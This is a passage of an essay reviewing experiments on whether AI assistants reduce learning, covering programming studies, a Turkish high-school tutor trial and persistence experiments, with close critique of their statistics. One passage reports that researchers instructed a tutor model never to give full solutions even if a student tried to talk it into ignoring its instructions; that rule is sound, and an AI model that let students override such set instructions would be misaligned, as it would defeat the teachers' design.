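The researchers interpret low connectivity in two ways. When it fell among ChatGPT users in the third session, they attributed this to familiarity with the setup and called it neural efficiency. When it was lower than in the group without tools, they took it as a sign that people were engaging less. Either interpretation could be right, but the EEG data don't show which. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page, they acknowledge that they didn't examine the strength of the brain signals, which might have helped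 to tell them apart.

Successful learning can also make a task take less effort. In Anderson's account, practice reduces the load on working memory, so weaker theta connectivity is roughly what one would expect in someone who has learned a skill well. Conversely, hard work doesn't guarantee learning. In Sweller and Cooper's experiment, the algebra students who solved every problem themselves must have worked much harder than those who studied worked examples, but they did no better on the test.

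To connect brain activity with learning, researchers would have to test people's unassisted writing afterward and check whether those with weaker connectivity had improved less. This study came closest in session 4, when former ChatGPT users wrote nine essays without help. Teachers and an AI judge both gave those essays high scores.

### From producing to checking

People who use AI at work mostly report that it makes thinking easier. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of tasks and rated whether six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort in each task than they would have without AI.

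Participants reported less effort with AI for recalling facts in 72 percent of the examples where that activity was relevant, for organizing ideas in 79 percent, and for solving problems in 69 percent. The figure for evaluation, which includes checking quality, was only 55 percent. Participants reported that evaluation took more effort with AI in 16 percent of examples, compared with about 4 or 5 percent for each of the other activities.

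Their written answers help explain the difference. They spent less effort finding information and producing material, and more verifying information, steering the AI and fitting its output to their needs. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. Similarly, Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot spent 22.4 percent of their session verifying its suggestions (cited in Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*). Mozannar's team didn't observe anyone working without Copilot, so we can't tell from this whether total effort went up or down.

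Lee and colleagues note that participants who reported less effort may have meant different things. They may have thought just as much but found it easier with support, which wouldn't be evidence that people put in less effort when they use AI. They may have handed the thinking to the AI, or simply thought less. Or they may have been reporting that the whole task was easier, when the question was about critical thinking. Such a question is also hard to answer accurately, because people have to compare a task they did with a version of it that they never did.

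### Which way the cause runs

Participants in the same survey reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale roughly halved the odds that they reported thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised those odds by about 30 percent.

People may trust the AI most on easy tasks, which don't need much thought whoever does them, so a link between trust and lower effort doesn't necessarily show that trust makes people careless. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking hadn't felt relevant to such a simple job.

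The same problem affects *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The researchers asked students how much they trusted AI, how routinely they used it in coursework, and how far they agreed with statements about their own thinking habits. They then fitted a path model, in which researchers assume which factors affect which others and use the survey answers to estimate the strength of each effect. They assumed that trust affects routine use, and that routine use affects three thinking habits.

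Students who trusted AI more tended to use it more. By the model's estimate, students who were one standard deviation higher in routine use scored 0.66 SD lower on reflection (noticing and questioning gaps in one's own understanding), 0.41 SD lower on critical thinking and 0.21 SD lower on the need to understand why things work. The association with reflection is very strong for a survey. Students who enjoyed technology and felt confident with computers also tended to use AI more, so the model links those traits to lower engagement too. The associations were no weaker among more advanced students or those with more AI experience. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because the estimate for trust's indirect effect on reflection (−0.39) lies outside its confidence interval (−0.54 to −0.45).

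The model can't show which variable causes which, because the researchers choose the direction of each arrow before they estimate anything. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's thinking, and that half of 200 students like to puzzle things out and half don't. If 20 of the first group and 70 of the second become heavy AI users, a survey would find that only 22 percent of heavy users like puzzling things out, compared with 73 percent of everyone else. The whole gap would come from who chose to use AI. A third factor, such as too many deadlines, could also make students reflect less and use AI more.

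This is a general weakness of cross-sectional surveys, in which each person answers only once. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations rather than causation, but they raise the possibility of a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate lose the ability to work alone and then have to delegate more. To test that, researchers would have to survey students before they start using AI and again later, or assign AI use at random, as in experiments where people gave up sooner on problems after using it.

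In the summer of 2026, Mali and colleagues asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming twice, once for when they use AI and once for when they don't. Differences between reflective and unreflective people can't explain a gap between two ratings by the same person. But people may save AI for particular kinds of work, and many of the ratings for programming without it may be based on old memories.

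### Effort that teaches and effort that doesn't

The programmers' ratings with and without AI differed significantly for 12 of the 26 statements. On a five-point scale, their agreement that they search documentation or forums was 1.73 points lower with AI. Their agreement that they step through code with a debugger (a tool for running a program line by line) was 1.23 points lower, as was their agreement that they become deeply focused. They also reported that with AI they broke problems into parts less often, talked less with colleagues about technical problems, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do.

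Ratings for solving challenging problems independently were practically unchanged, at 4.06 with AI and 3.85 without, but we can't take this as evidence that programmers still do the hard thinking themselves. The full statement was about solving them "independently without any interaction with other humans", so a programmer who gets the solution from an AI and never asks a colleague can agree with it completely. The result also only just passed the statistical test for "practically unchanged", with a p-value of 0.0497 against a cutoff of 0.05.

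Not all of the clear reductions in effort matter for learning. Effort teaches something if it leaves the person better able to do a similar task next time. The programmer with the download script loses nothing by delegating setup code she has typed many times, but working out why one missing file stopped the other downloads would have taught her something. When she looks something up, she learns little from finding the right page but may learn a lot from reading the rule on it. In the survey, searching fell by 1.73 points and reading documentation by 0.94, so perhaps more of the saved effort was in finding pages than in reading them. The reductions in breaking down problems and using a debugger are more worrying, since a beginner needs practice at both.

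Work that is routine for an expert may be new to a beginner. After the researchers reversed the scores for negative statements, programmers with at least five years of experience rated the statements 0.64 points lower with AI on average, while those with less experience rated them 0.10 lower. If these differences reflected lost practice, most of the loss would fall on the people who need practice least. But the less experienced group had only 14 people, and 12 of them had spent two years or less programming without AI, so they may not notice what they lose by using it.

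Lee and colleagues also worry about routine work, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that automation takes away the ordinary cases on which people would have maintained their judgment and leaves them only the exceptional ones. This is mainly a worry about deskilling, since a beginner has no judgment yet to maintain.

For beginners, the shift from producing to checking seems to be the bigger problem. Checking takes effort, but judging by Kessler's LISP results, it mainly teaches people to check. It also requires knowledge that beginners may not have. In Lee's survey, 58 of the 319 participants described obstacles to inspecting the AI's answers, such as not knowing enough about the subject. Only 13 said they thought critically to improve their own skills. One of them, after asking ChatGPT to fix some code, made sure to understand the solution well enough to "do it by myself next time".

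## Experiments with programmers

Shen and Tamkin ran the experiment closest to the case of the programmer with the download script. Their 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks side by side. All wrote Python at least once a week, and more than half had coded for at least seven years, but none had used Trio.

After a warm-up exercise without AI, the participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and could handle missing ones. All participants had instructions with examples, could search the web, and were told to work as fast as they could. The researchers gave a random half of them a chat assistant, running on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the complete solution to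 either task on request.

Immediately afterward, they all took a quiz without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and explain concepts in 14 questions worth a total of 27 points. One question was about what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks raises an unhandled error, the kind of rule that stopped our programmer's downloads. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions so that syntax errors wouldn't affect the scores.

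People who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percent. The effect size was 0.738 SD. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred (p = 0.010). With only 26 people in each group, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for how quickly people finished the warm-up, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of coding experience.

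The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either (p = 0.391), even though it could have written all the code in seconds. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. It did help people finish. Everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time. That should have put the control group at a disadvantage on the quiz, since those four had worked through less of the material.

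The two groups worked for similar amounts of time, so lost time on task can't explain much of the gap. The AI users seem to have learned less per minute. The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading, which fits Kessler's finding that people mostly get better at what they practice. Someone who works with generated code reads plenty of it but has less to fix. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

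### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of the 26 people into six patterns based on how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | Had the AI write the code and used it as it was | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two at first, then delegated | 35% | 22 min |
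| Iterative debugging | 4 | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 24% | 31 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 68% | 24 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 86% | 24 min |

If we weight the patterns by their size, AI users averaged about 51 percent, which puts the control group at about 66 percent. So the seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as people without AI, in about the same time. The two who had the assistant write the code and then asked about it did better, using the code much like a worked example. The AI users' lower average was due entirely to the twelve people who used the assistant in the other three ways.

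This table is weak evidence of how well each method works. A group of two is too small to judge a method by, since the group's average would have fallen by 13 points if one person had scored 60 percent instead of 86. Participants also chose their own pattern, so the iterative debuggers, who took the longest and scored the lowest, may have been confused by the task and might have done just as badly without the assistant.

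Complete delegation was also uncommon. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for an explanation at least once, and four asked only for code. The average loss of 0.74 SD therefore comes from a group in which most people made some effort to understand Trio. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the loss would have been larger if everyone had fully delegated.

The instruction to hurry probably encouraged participants to delegate work to the assistant. One wrote that the time limit had led them to spend less time than usual building a mental model, and another admitted to getting lazy. The participants also had no particular reason to learn Trio, since none of them needed it for their job. A developer who expects to use a library for two years might read the assistant's code more carefully, although deadlines at work could also encourage delegation.

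### Learning from errors

Shen and Tamkin argue that the gap arose because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. The median number of errors was three in the control group and one among AI users. Only two of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error were in the control group.

Most of the errors were misspelled names, which a person corrects in seconds without learning much. But the control group also met more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python issues a warning if a programmer calls an asynchronous function (one that can pause while other tasks run) but forgets the keyword "await", because the function then never runs. Another error appears if she calls a function while passing it to Trio, instead of passing the function itself for Trio to call. To fix either error, she has to work out how Trio starts tasks,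 which the quiz tested.

Nine people pasted the assistant's code directly and nine retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took much longer but did no better on the quiz, which supports the view that thinking matters more than typing.

Encountering errors can't be the only way to gain understanding, though, because the two people with the highest average score had the assistant write their code and learned by asking about it afterward. The researchers also didn't control which errors each person encountered, so we can't separate the effect of the errors from other differences between the groups. A direct test of this explanation would give people the same AI help and vary only the number of bugs they had to fix.

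In the first of two early pilot studies, about 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether people followed the rule. In their last pilot, with 20 people, the loss was 1.7 SD, more than twice what they found in the main study. Effects often look larger in small pilots, and the researchers had allowed for this when they planned the main study's size. They had also seen people without AI struggle with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so they added hints about it before the main study.

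The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, and the work on retrieval practice showed that a test a week later can give a very different result.

### What students remember two days later

Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues at the University of New South Wales added a delayed test in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026). They gave undergraduate computer science students 30 minutes to work on three introductory C programming problems. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off. They analyzed results from 55 of the 59 students.

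The students then answered ten open questions about the problems without access to their code. Some questions were on general programming concepts and some on details of the student's own solution. The students answered the same questions again 48 hours later, and three markers who didn't know which group a student was in scored every answer.

| Average score | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
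| Code, with help available | 89% | 69% |
| Recall, immediately | 41% | 53% |
| Recall, after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The recall gap was 0.71 SD at first and 0.77 SD two days later, about the same size as the loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Students who had used ChatGPT learned less initially but didn't forget faster. The prediction that the gap should widen with time could still be right, because two days is shorter than a week, and both groups had practiced recalling the material when they first took the quiz, which should have slowed forgetting in both.

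Unlike the developers learning Trio, the students with AI spent much less time on the work, averaging 16.4 minutes against 24.1 for the others. The last and hardest problem took them 5.9 minutes against 11.4, and three students with ChatGPT finished it in under a minute. The ChatGPT group scored slightly more immediate recall points per minute worked, 2.5 against 2.2. This measure is crude because students could have answered some of the general questions before they started, but it shows that shorter time on task could account for the whole loss in this experiment. If so, a teacher might be able to repair the loss by setting more problems. Bergh and Vassar acknowledge that they can't separate the time students spent from how deeply they engaged.

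Immediately after the session, 85 percent of students without AI could accurately reproduce a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48 percent of those with ChatGPT. But recall isn't the same as skill. An expert programmer might not remember a line of code she wrote that morning and still be able to write the code again in a minute. A fourth C problem without any help would have been a more relevant test, but the students didn't get one.

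Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted what came back. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The paper doesn't report recall scores separately for these two groups, so we don't know whether the students who delegated account for most of the loss. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it for questions and hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept returning to the same points and the student never reached the third problem. Using a chatbot to get explanations takes some skill, and an ordinary chatbot doesn't always make it easy.

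### Finding bugs in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* tested 35 students, academics and developers and compared each person with themselves, which avoids the problem that one group may happen to contain better programmers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java code by hand and another with an LLM chatbot, and only read the description of a third problem. Nobody knew that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted bugs in both pieces of code and in a finished solution to the third problem, and asked people to find them without help.

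| Code | Bugs found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the LLM | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Adjusted for experience and other factors, the estimated time to find each bug was 32.5 seconds in code people had written by hand, 41.6 seconds in code they had written with the LLM and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code. The difference between hand-written and LLM-assisted code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

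Participants who worked with the LLM kept most of the understanding that comes from writing the code. Depending on the measure, they had roughly 60 to 80 percent of the advantage that people who wrote the code themselves had over people who were new to it. They also saved about ten minutes of programming time and spent only half a minute longer searching the code for bugs. That looks worthwhile for tasks this small, where each solution was a single function. Several participants said they expected the difference to grow with larger programs, but the experiment did not measure this.

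Results varied a good deal around the average. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and the screen recordings showed no obvious sign that people used the time they saved to test more thoroughly. Five participants said that making mistakes while programming had helped them find the planted bugs. One said they had "already made the mistakes" and so knew what to look out for. These comments fit Shen and Tamkin's explanation, which the participants had not heard of, as far as is known.

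### When an agent writes the files

A chatbot user still has to describe the problem, copy the answer and fit it into her program. A coding agent lets her skip the last two steps. Shen and Tamkin therefore expected agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, since some of their participants had clearly been thinking while they worked out what to ask.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent with 54 computer science students. The students had 50 minutes to build a web page for a tic-tac-toe variant with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Those with the agent could type a request and accept or reject its edits. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, gave only general syntax help with a few lines of example code, and refused anything more. Both tools used GPT-4.1. Because both groups had AI, the study compares having the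 AI write the program with writing it oneself with some help.

Students with the agent built more accurate pages and finished sooner. All the students then answered questions about their own code without seeing it, except for short extracts in some questions.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
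| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

The overall difference was more than 0.8 standard deviations. Agent users scored 59 percent on recognizing their own code, which is especially low because guessing would have given 50 percent. But a programmer doesn't need to remember which of two equivalent versions she used. Knowing what a piece of code is for matters more, and the gap on that measure was 23 points.

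The groups did equally well on the last question, both scoring about 75 percent. Balepur and colleagues suggest that it may have been too easy, but those scores left room for better-informed students to do better. They also suggest that agent users understood how the page behaved without knowing the code behind it. This explanation seems more likely, and it is somewhat reassuring because predicting the effect of a change is a large part of maintaining software.

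After the questions, students had 20 minutes to extend their page with colored symbols, a reset button and another way to win. Both groups could use the limited chatbot but not the agent, so the test wasn't fully unassisted. The two groups were about equally accurate.

The researchers explain this by two effects that cancel out. In their statistical model, the agent users' better starting code raised their accuracy on the extension by about 18 percentage points, and their poorer understanding lowered it by about 20. The total effect of having the agent was close to zero, but with a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomize how well people understood their code, and those who understood it better may have been better programmers in ways the short background quiz missed.

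Of the 27 agent users, 25 pasted the requirements into the agent at some point, and such requests made up 79 percent of their prompts. The few who reviewed the agent's edits file by file got 78 percent of the questions right, compared with 62 percent for those who accepted edits just by typing the next request. The reviewers had also scored higher on the background quiz, so careful review may not explain the difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84 percent.

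The students who used the agent realized that they understood their code less well, but they still preferred the easier tool. One rarely reviewed the changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Unlike Roediger and Karpicke's students, who misjudged how much they would remember, the agent users judged their own understanding fairly accurately, so simply warning people may not change much.

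### Explaining the code before using it

If people learn little because they accept code without thinking about it, a tool could require them to think first. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, tested this idea with 78 novices, all students or recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use.

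Participants had 90 minutes to build an app in which students enroll in courses and get a warning if two courses overlap. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The manual group had documentation but no AI. The unrestricted group could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside their code editor and insert its code with one click. The gated group had the same model, but an explanation gate blocked each attempt to insert its code and asked them to explain the code's logic and how it handled changes to the app's data. A second model, GPT-4o, scored the explanation from 1 to 5. They could insert the code if they scored 3 or more, which required saying how the parts worked together. Otherwise they got a few guiding questions and had to try again.

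On average, people reached the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass it each time. Most of the rejected explanations just restated the request or repeated the names in the code.

Sankaranarayanan then planted a bug in each person's app and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it without AI. The altered code no longer waited for the server to confirm an enrollment before showing it on the screen, or undid the change if the enrollment failed. A course would appear in the student's schedule and vanish when the page reloaded.

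| Group (26 people each) | App's test score | Building time | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 65% | 88 min | 18 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 (23%) |
| AI with explanation gate | 89% | 65 min | 16 (62%) |

The manual group's result is hard to compare with the others because, by one measure in the paper, the group had met only 42 percent of the requirements when time ran out. Many of them were therefore looking for the bug in a smaller, less finished program. The two AI groups are easier to compare because their apps were about equally good. The gate raised the share of people who could fix the bug by 38 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

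This experiment supports Shen and Tamkin's findings about usage patterns with evidence that more screen recordings couldn't provide. In the unrestricted group, the six people who fixed the bug had asked for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for those who failed. That difference could simply mean that stronger programmers ask more questions. But people in the gated group were required to explain their code, and they did much better than the unrestricted group.

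But the gate may have helped partly by hinting at the answer. Participants had to explain how the code handled changes to the app's data, and the planted bug was an error in how it did so. One sample of a passing explanation even included the fact that the keyword "await" makes the app wait for the database before it updates the list of courses, and part of the bug was that this keyword had been deleted. Of the gated participants who fixed the bug, 64 percent said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in another part of the program, such as the check for overlapping courses, would have been a fairer test of whether they understood the whole app. The gated group also spent 16 minutes longer building the app, and some of the benefit may come from that extra time.

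Sankaranarayanan also tries to measure "epistemic debt", or how far a person's software exceeds their ability to fix it. The formula subtracts the percentage of people who fixed the bug from the average test score of their apps, giving 69.3 for the unrestricted group and 27.6 for the gated one. Since one figure is a proportion of people and the other is a score, the difference doesn't measure anything in particular, and the repair rates alone are more informative.

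### What delegation costs

Everyone had AI in both the agent experiment and the comparison between the two AI groups in the gate experiment. The groups differed in how much of the work the tool left to them, and in both cases the people who had to do more of it knew more afterward. This is better evidence against delegation than a comparison of AI with no AI, where people using AI might have learned less because the chat window distracted them.

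Most of these tests covered only one library or program, not general programming ability. An early experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), with novices learning introductory Python, came closer to measuring general ability. According to *Knowledge Markers* (Mayr, 2026), learners with an AI code generator completed more tasks, scored higher on them, and did no worse on later tasks without it. Bergh and Vassar report that the same experiment found no significant difference in retention, either immediately or a week later. This is a counterexample to the idea that generated code always reduces learning, although a modest loss could have gone undetected.

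Other results are also mixed. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites experiments with 15 and 21 people in which AI made no clear difference to how well participants understood code, but experiments that small could easily miss a loss of 0.7 SD. Mayr cites one study in which students who relied more on LLMs for writing and debugging code got lower final grades, and another that found no clear difference. Struggling students may rely on AI more, so poor performance could have led to the AI use. In *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), Lehmann and colleagues tried to explain such contrasts by examining when LLMs help or hurt learning.

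The evidence so far suggests that programmers who delegate to AI usually learn less about the code or library they use, sometimes so much less that they can't fix a bug. It's less clear that delegating a single task makes them worse programmers. General skill presumably comes from many particular lessons of this kind, so the losses might add up over hundreds of tasks, but most of these experiments lasted no more than a couple of hours.

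People may be able to avoid the loss in skill without giving up much speed. In Shen and Tamkin's small groups, those who delegated everything finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves, but scored 26 points lower on the quiz. The explanation gate added about 16 minutes for novices, but they still finished much sooner than the people who worked by hand, most of whom used nearly the full 90 minutes and completed less.

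## Experiments in mathematics and reading that found a loss

The programming experiments were small, and most took place in a single sitting. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a much larger experiment, run in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. They gave nearly 1,000 students an ordinary chatbot, a guided AI tutor or no AI during practice, then tested them all without AI. Students with the chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with no AI during practice, but 17 percent lower on the exam.

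### Four lessons, each with an exam

The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, on topics such as logic, probability and the equations of lines. The teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Students then practiced on a set of problems, and finally took an exam with their books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Practice and exam both counted toward grades, so students had a reason to try hard at each.

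The school had already placed students in classes at random, apart from honors classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Control classes practiced with their textbook and notes. Other classes also got laptops with GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The rest got GPT Tutor, which used the same window and model but different instructions.

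| Condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base (open chatbot) | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor (guided tutor) | 65% | 32% |

These figures adjust for students' earlier grades and other factors. The 17 percent loss is relative to a low score, so it amounts to about five points out of 100, with a margin of error of about four points. That is roughly 0.2 standard deviations, far less than the 0.7 that Shen and Tamkin found among programmers. The researchers also preregistered a simpler comparison without the adjustments, in which the loss was 3.5 points, or about 11 percent.

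That loss, which may sound minor, came after no more than about 40 minutes of practice, and each exam tested only what students had just practiced. The experiment doesn't show whether such losses add up over a school year.

### How the tutor worked

GPT Base was also supposed to be a tutor. The researchers told the model to help the student solve the problem, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student could get the answer just by asking for it.

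The researchers instructed GPT Tutor never to give the full solution, even if a student tried to talk it into ignoring its instructions. It had to ask what the student had done so far before helping, then give as little information as possible, adding more only if the student was still stuck. Its hints could include the next step, and it could tell students whether their answer was right.

Teachers supplied the correct solution to every problem, along with common mistakes and how to respond to them. One problem asked 11th graders to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Parallel lines have the same slope, which here is 2/3, and the answer is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. If a student hadn't started, the model was to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2 because that is the number in front of x, the model was to warn her that she couldn't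 read the slope directly from an equation in this form.

GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in two ways: it withheld answers, and it had the correct ones. The second difference mattered a lot in 2023, because GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Perhaps GPT Base had simply taught students the wrong methods.

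Bastani and colleagues used matched practice and exam problems to test whether the chatbot's faulty reasoning had misled students. If it had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice version the chatbot often got wrong in this way. Its faulty reasoning did lower their practice scores, but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much, even though high-school students who were reading the solutions should have caught these more easily than faulty reasoning. It therefore looks as if many were copying.

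Current models would rarely get these problems wrong, so students who copied their answers would earn nearly full marks on the practice problems. The effect on their exam scores is hard to predict. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the researchers' statistical model gives an exam loss of 3.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points.

### What students typed and what they thought they had learned

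In the first session, 38 percent of opening messages to GPT Base just repeated the question, and another 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, requests for the answer were the most common opening, at 36 percent. Requests for help never made up more than 15 percent.

Students with GPT Tutor often began by pasting in the question too. But by the fourth session they most often opened with an answer they had worked out themselves (24 percent), followed by a request for help with how to solve the problem (22 percent). They also sent more messages per problem than students with GPT Base and spent about two minutes longer in the chat than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes.

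In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked about concepts may have been better learners from the start. This experiment assigned tools to classes at random, so the tool must have caused most of the difference in how students behaved. Many of the students who would have asked GPT Base for the answer must have been willing to work, since similar students did work when asking didn't get them the answer.

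Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor did no better than the control group but thought they had. The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with the control group, students with GPT Base offered about two more minutes and students with GPT Tutor nearly four more.

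*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a board-game experiment. Players did better while they had AI help, but had no reliable advantage once they lost it. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people. After playing unaided, people who had used the AI still rated their success higher than people who had never had it.

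The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, produced no significant improvement on the exam. The estimate was precise enough to make a gain of more than about two points unlikely. Some other AI tools have raised unassisted scores, but this one seems to have helped students mainly with the practice problems. Its hints could include the next step, so a student could finish a problem without being able to find that step herself.

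### Ten to fifteen minutes with ChatGPT

Students can also lose practice by giving up. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured both unassisted performance and persistence, meaning whether people keep working on a problem or abandon it. If using AI makes people less persistent, they could get less practice even on tasks they later do without it.

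The researchers ran three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, each lasting about 10 to 15 minutes. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a random half of them had an AI assistant in a sidebar that had already been given each problem. The assistant then disappeared mid-task, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem by clicking a button.

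| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved in control group | Skipping in the final problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | Higher after AI |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | No significant difference |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% after AI, 1% in control group |

In the first experiment, participants did 12 increasingly hard fraction problems, starting with 3/5 + 1/4, before the final three. A gap of 17 percentage points is surprisingly large after such brief use of ChatGPT, but the researchers found a flaw in how they had selected participants for the comparison.

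The researchers hadn't given anyone a pretest. Without one, people who can't do fractions are easy to identify in the control group, because they get the early problems wrong, but harder to identify in the AI group, where ChatGPT may help them get the same problems right. The control group can then end up with fewer weak participants than the AI group. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, of whom 80 would each solve 80 percent of the final problems and 20 would solve none. Both groups should average 64 percent. If only the control group loses its 20 weak participants, its average rises to 80 percent, and AI seems to have caused a loss of 16 points even though it had no effect.

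For the second experiment, the researchers had everyone solve three fraction problems unaided before learning which group they were in, so that ability could be judged on problems nobody had done with AI. They gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those three problems and removed it before the final test, so that both groups lost an aid. The gap shrank to six points, which on a three-problem test means one more unsolved problem for every five or six people.

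The smaller gap is more trustworthy. It also appeared when the researchers looked only at people who had solved all three pretest problems. Among them, the control group solved 85 percent of the final problems and the AI group solved 78 percent (p = 0.03). The evidence on persistence was weaker in this subgroup. People skipped 7 percent of the problems after using AI and 5 percent in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

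### The reading experiment

In the third experiment, 201 people read pairs of short texts that disagreed about something, such as whether esports are sports, and chose how the second author would respond to the first. One group answered five questions with GPT-5, while the control group answered them with a sidebar of general reading tips. Both groups then answered three more without either aid. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or got an unaided practice question wrong, which left 168.

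The AI group's solve rate on the final problems was 13 percentage points lower, a loss of 0.42 SD. The true loss could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 SD. People who had used AI also skipped more problems. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. If everyone who skipped a problem would otherwise have got it right, skipping would explain about half of the loss.

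The difference in skipping depends on few people, though. Among 85 participants with three problems each, a rate of 8 percent is only about 20 skipped problems. When the researchers removed the two lowest scorers in the AI group, the rate fell to 6 percent, which was still significantly higher than in the control group. Of the three experiments, only this one and the flawed first one provide evidence that AI made people give up more.

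### The people who asked for answers

In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group mainly asked the assistant for answers, and the loss was concentrated among them. They did worse on the final problems than both the control group and the rest of the AI group, who had used the assistant in other ways or not at all. If the others lost nothing, a six-point loss for the whole AI group implies a loss of about ten points for those who mainly asked for answers.

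Like the programmers who delegated, these people chose how to use the assistant, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. Liu and colleagues point out that the answer-seekers also did worse than they had on the pretest. That comparison may not fully account for differences in ability, because the pretest had only one-step problems, such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three final problems had several steps. Even control participants with perfect pretests got 15 percent of the final problems wrong, so some decline was likely anyway. The pretest also can't show whether someone would lose interest halfway through.

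The guided tutor in Turkey is better evidence that asking for answers causes the loss, because the researchers controlled whether students could get the answer.

### Lost practice, or a brief dip

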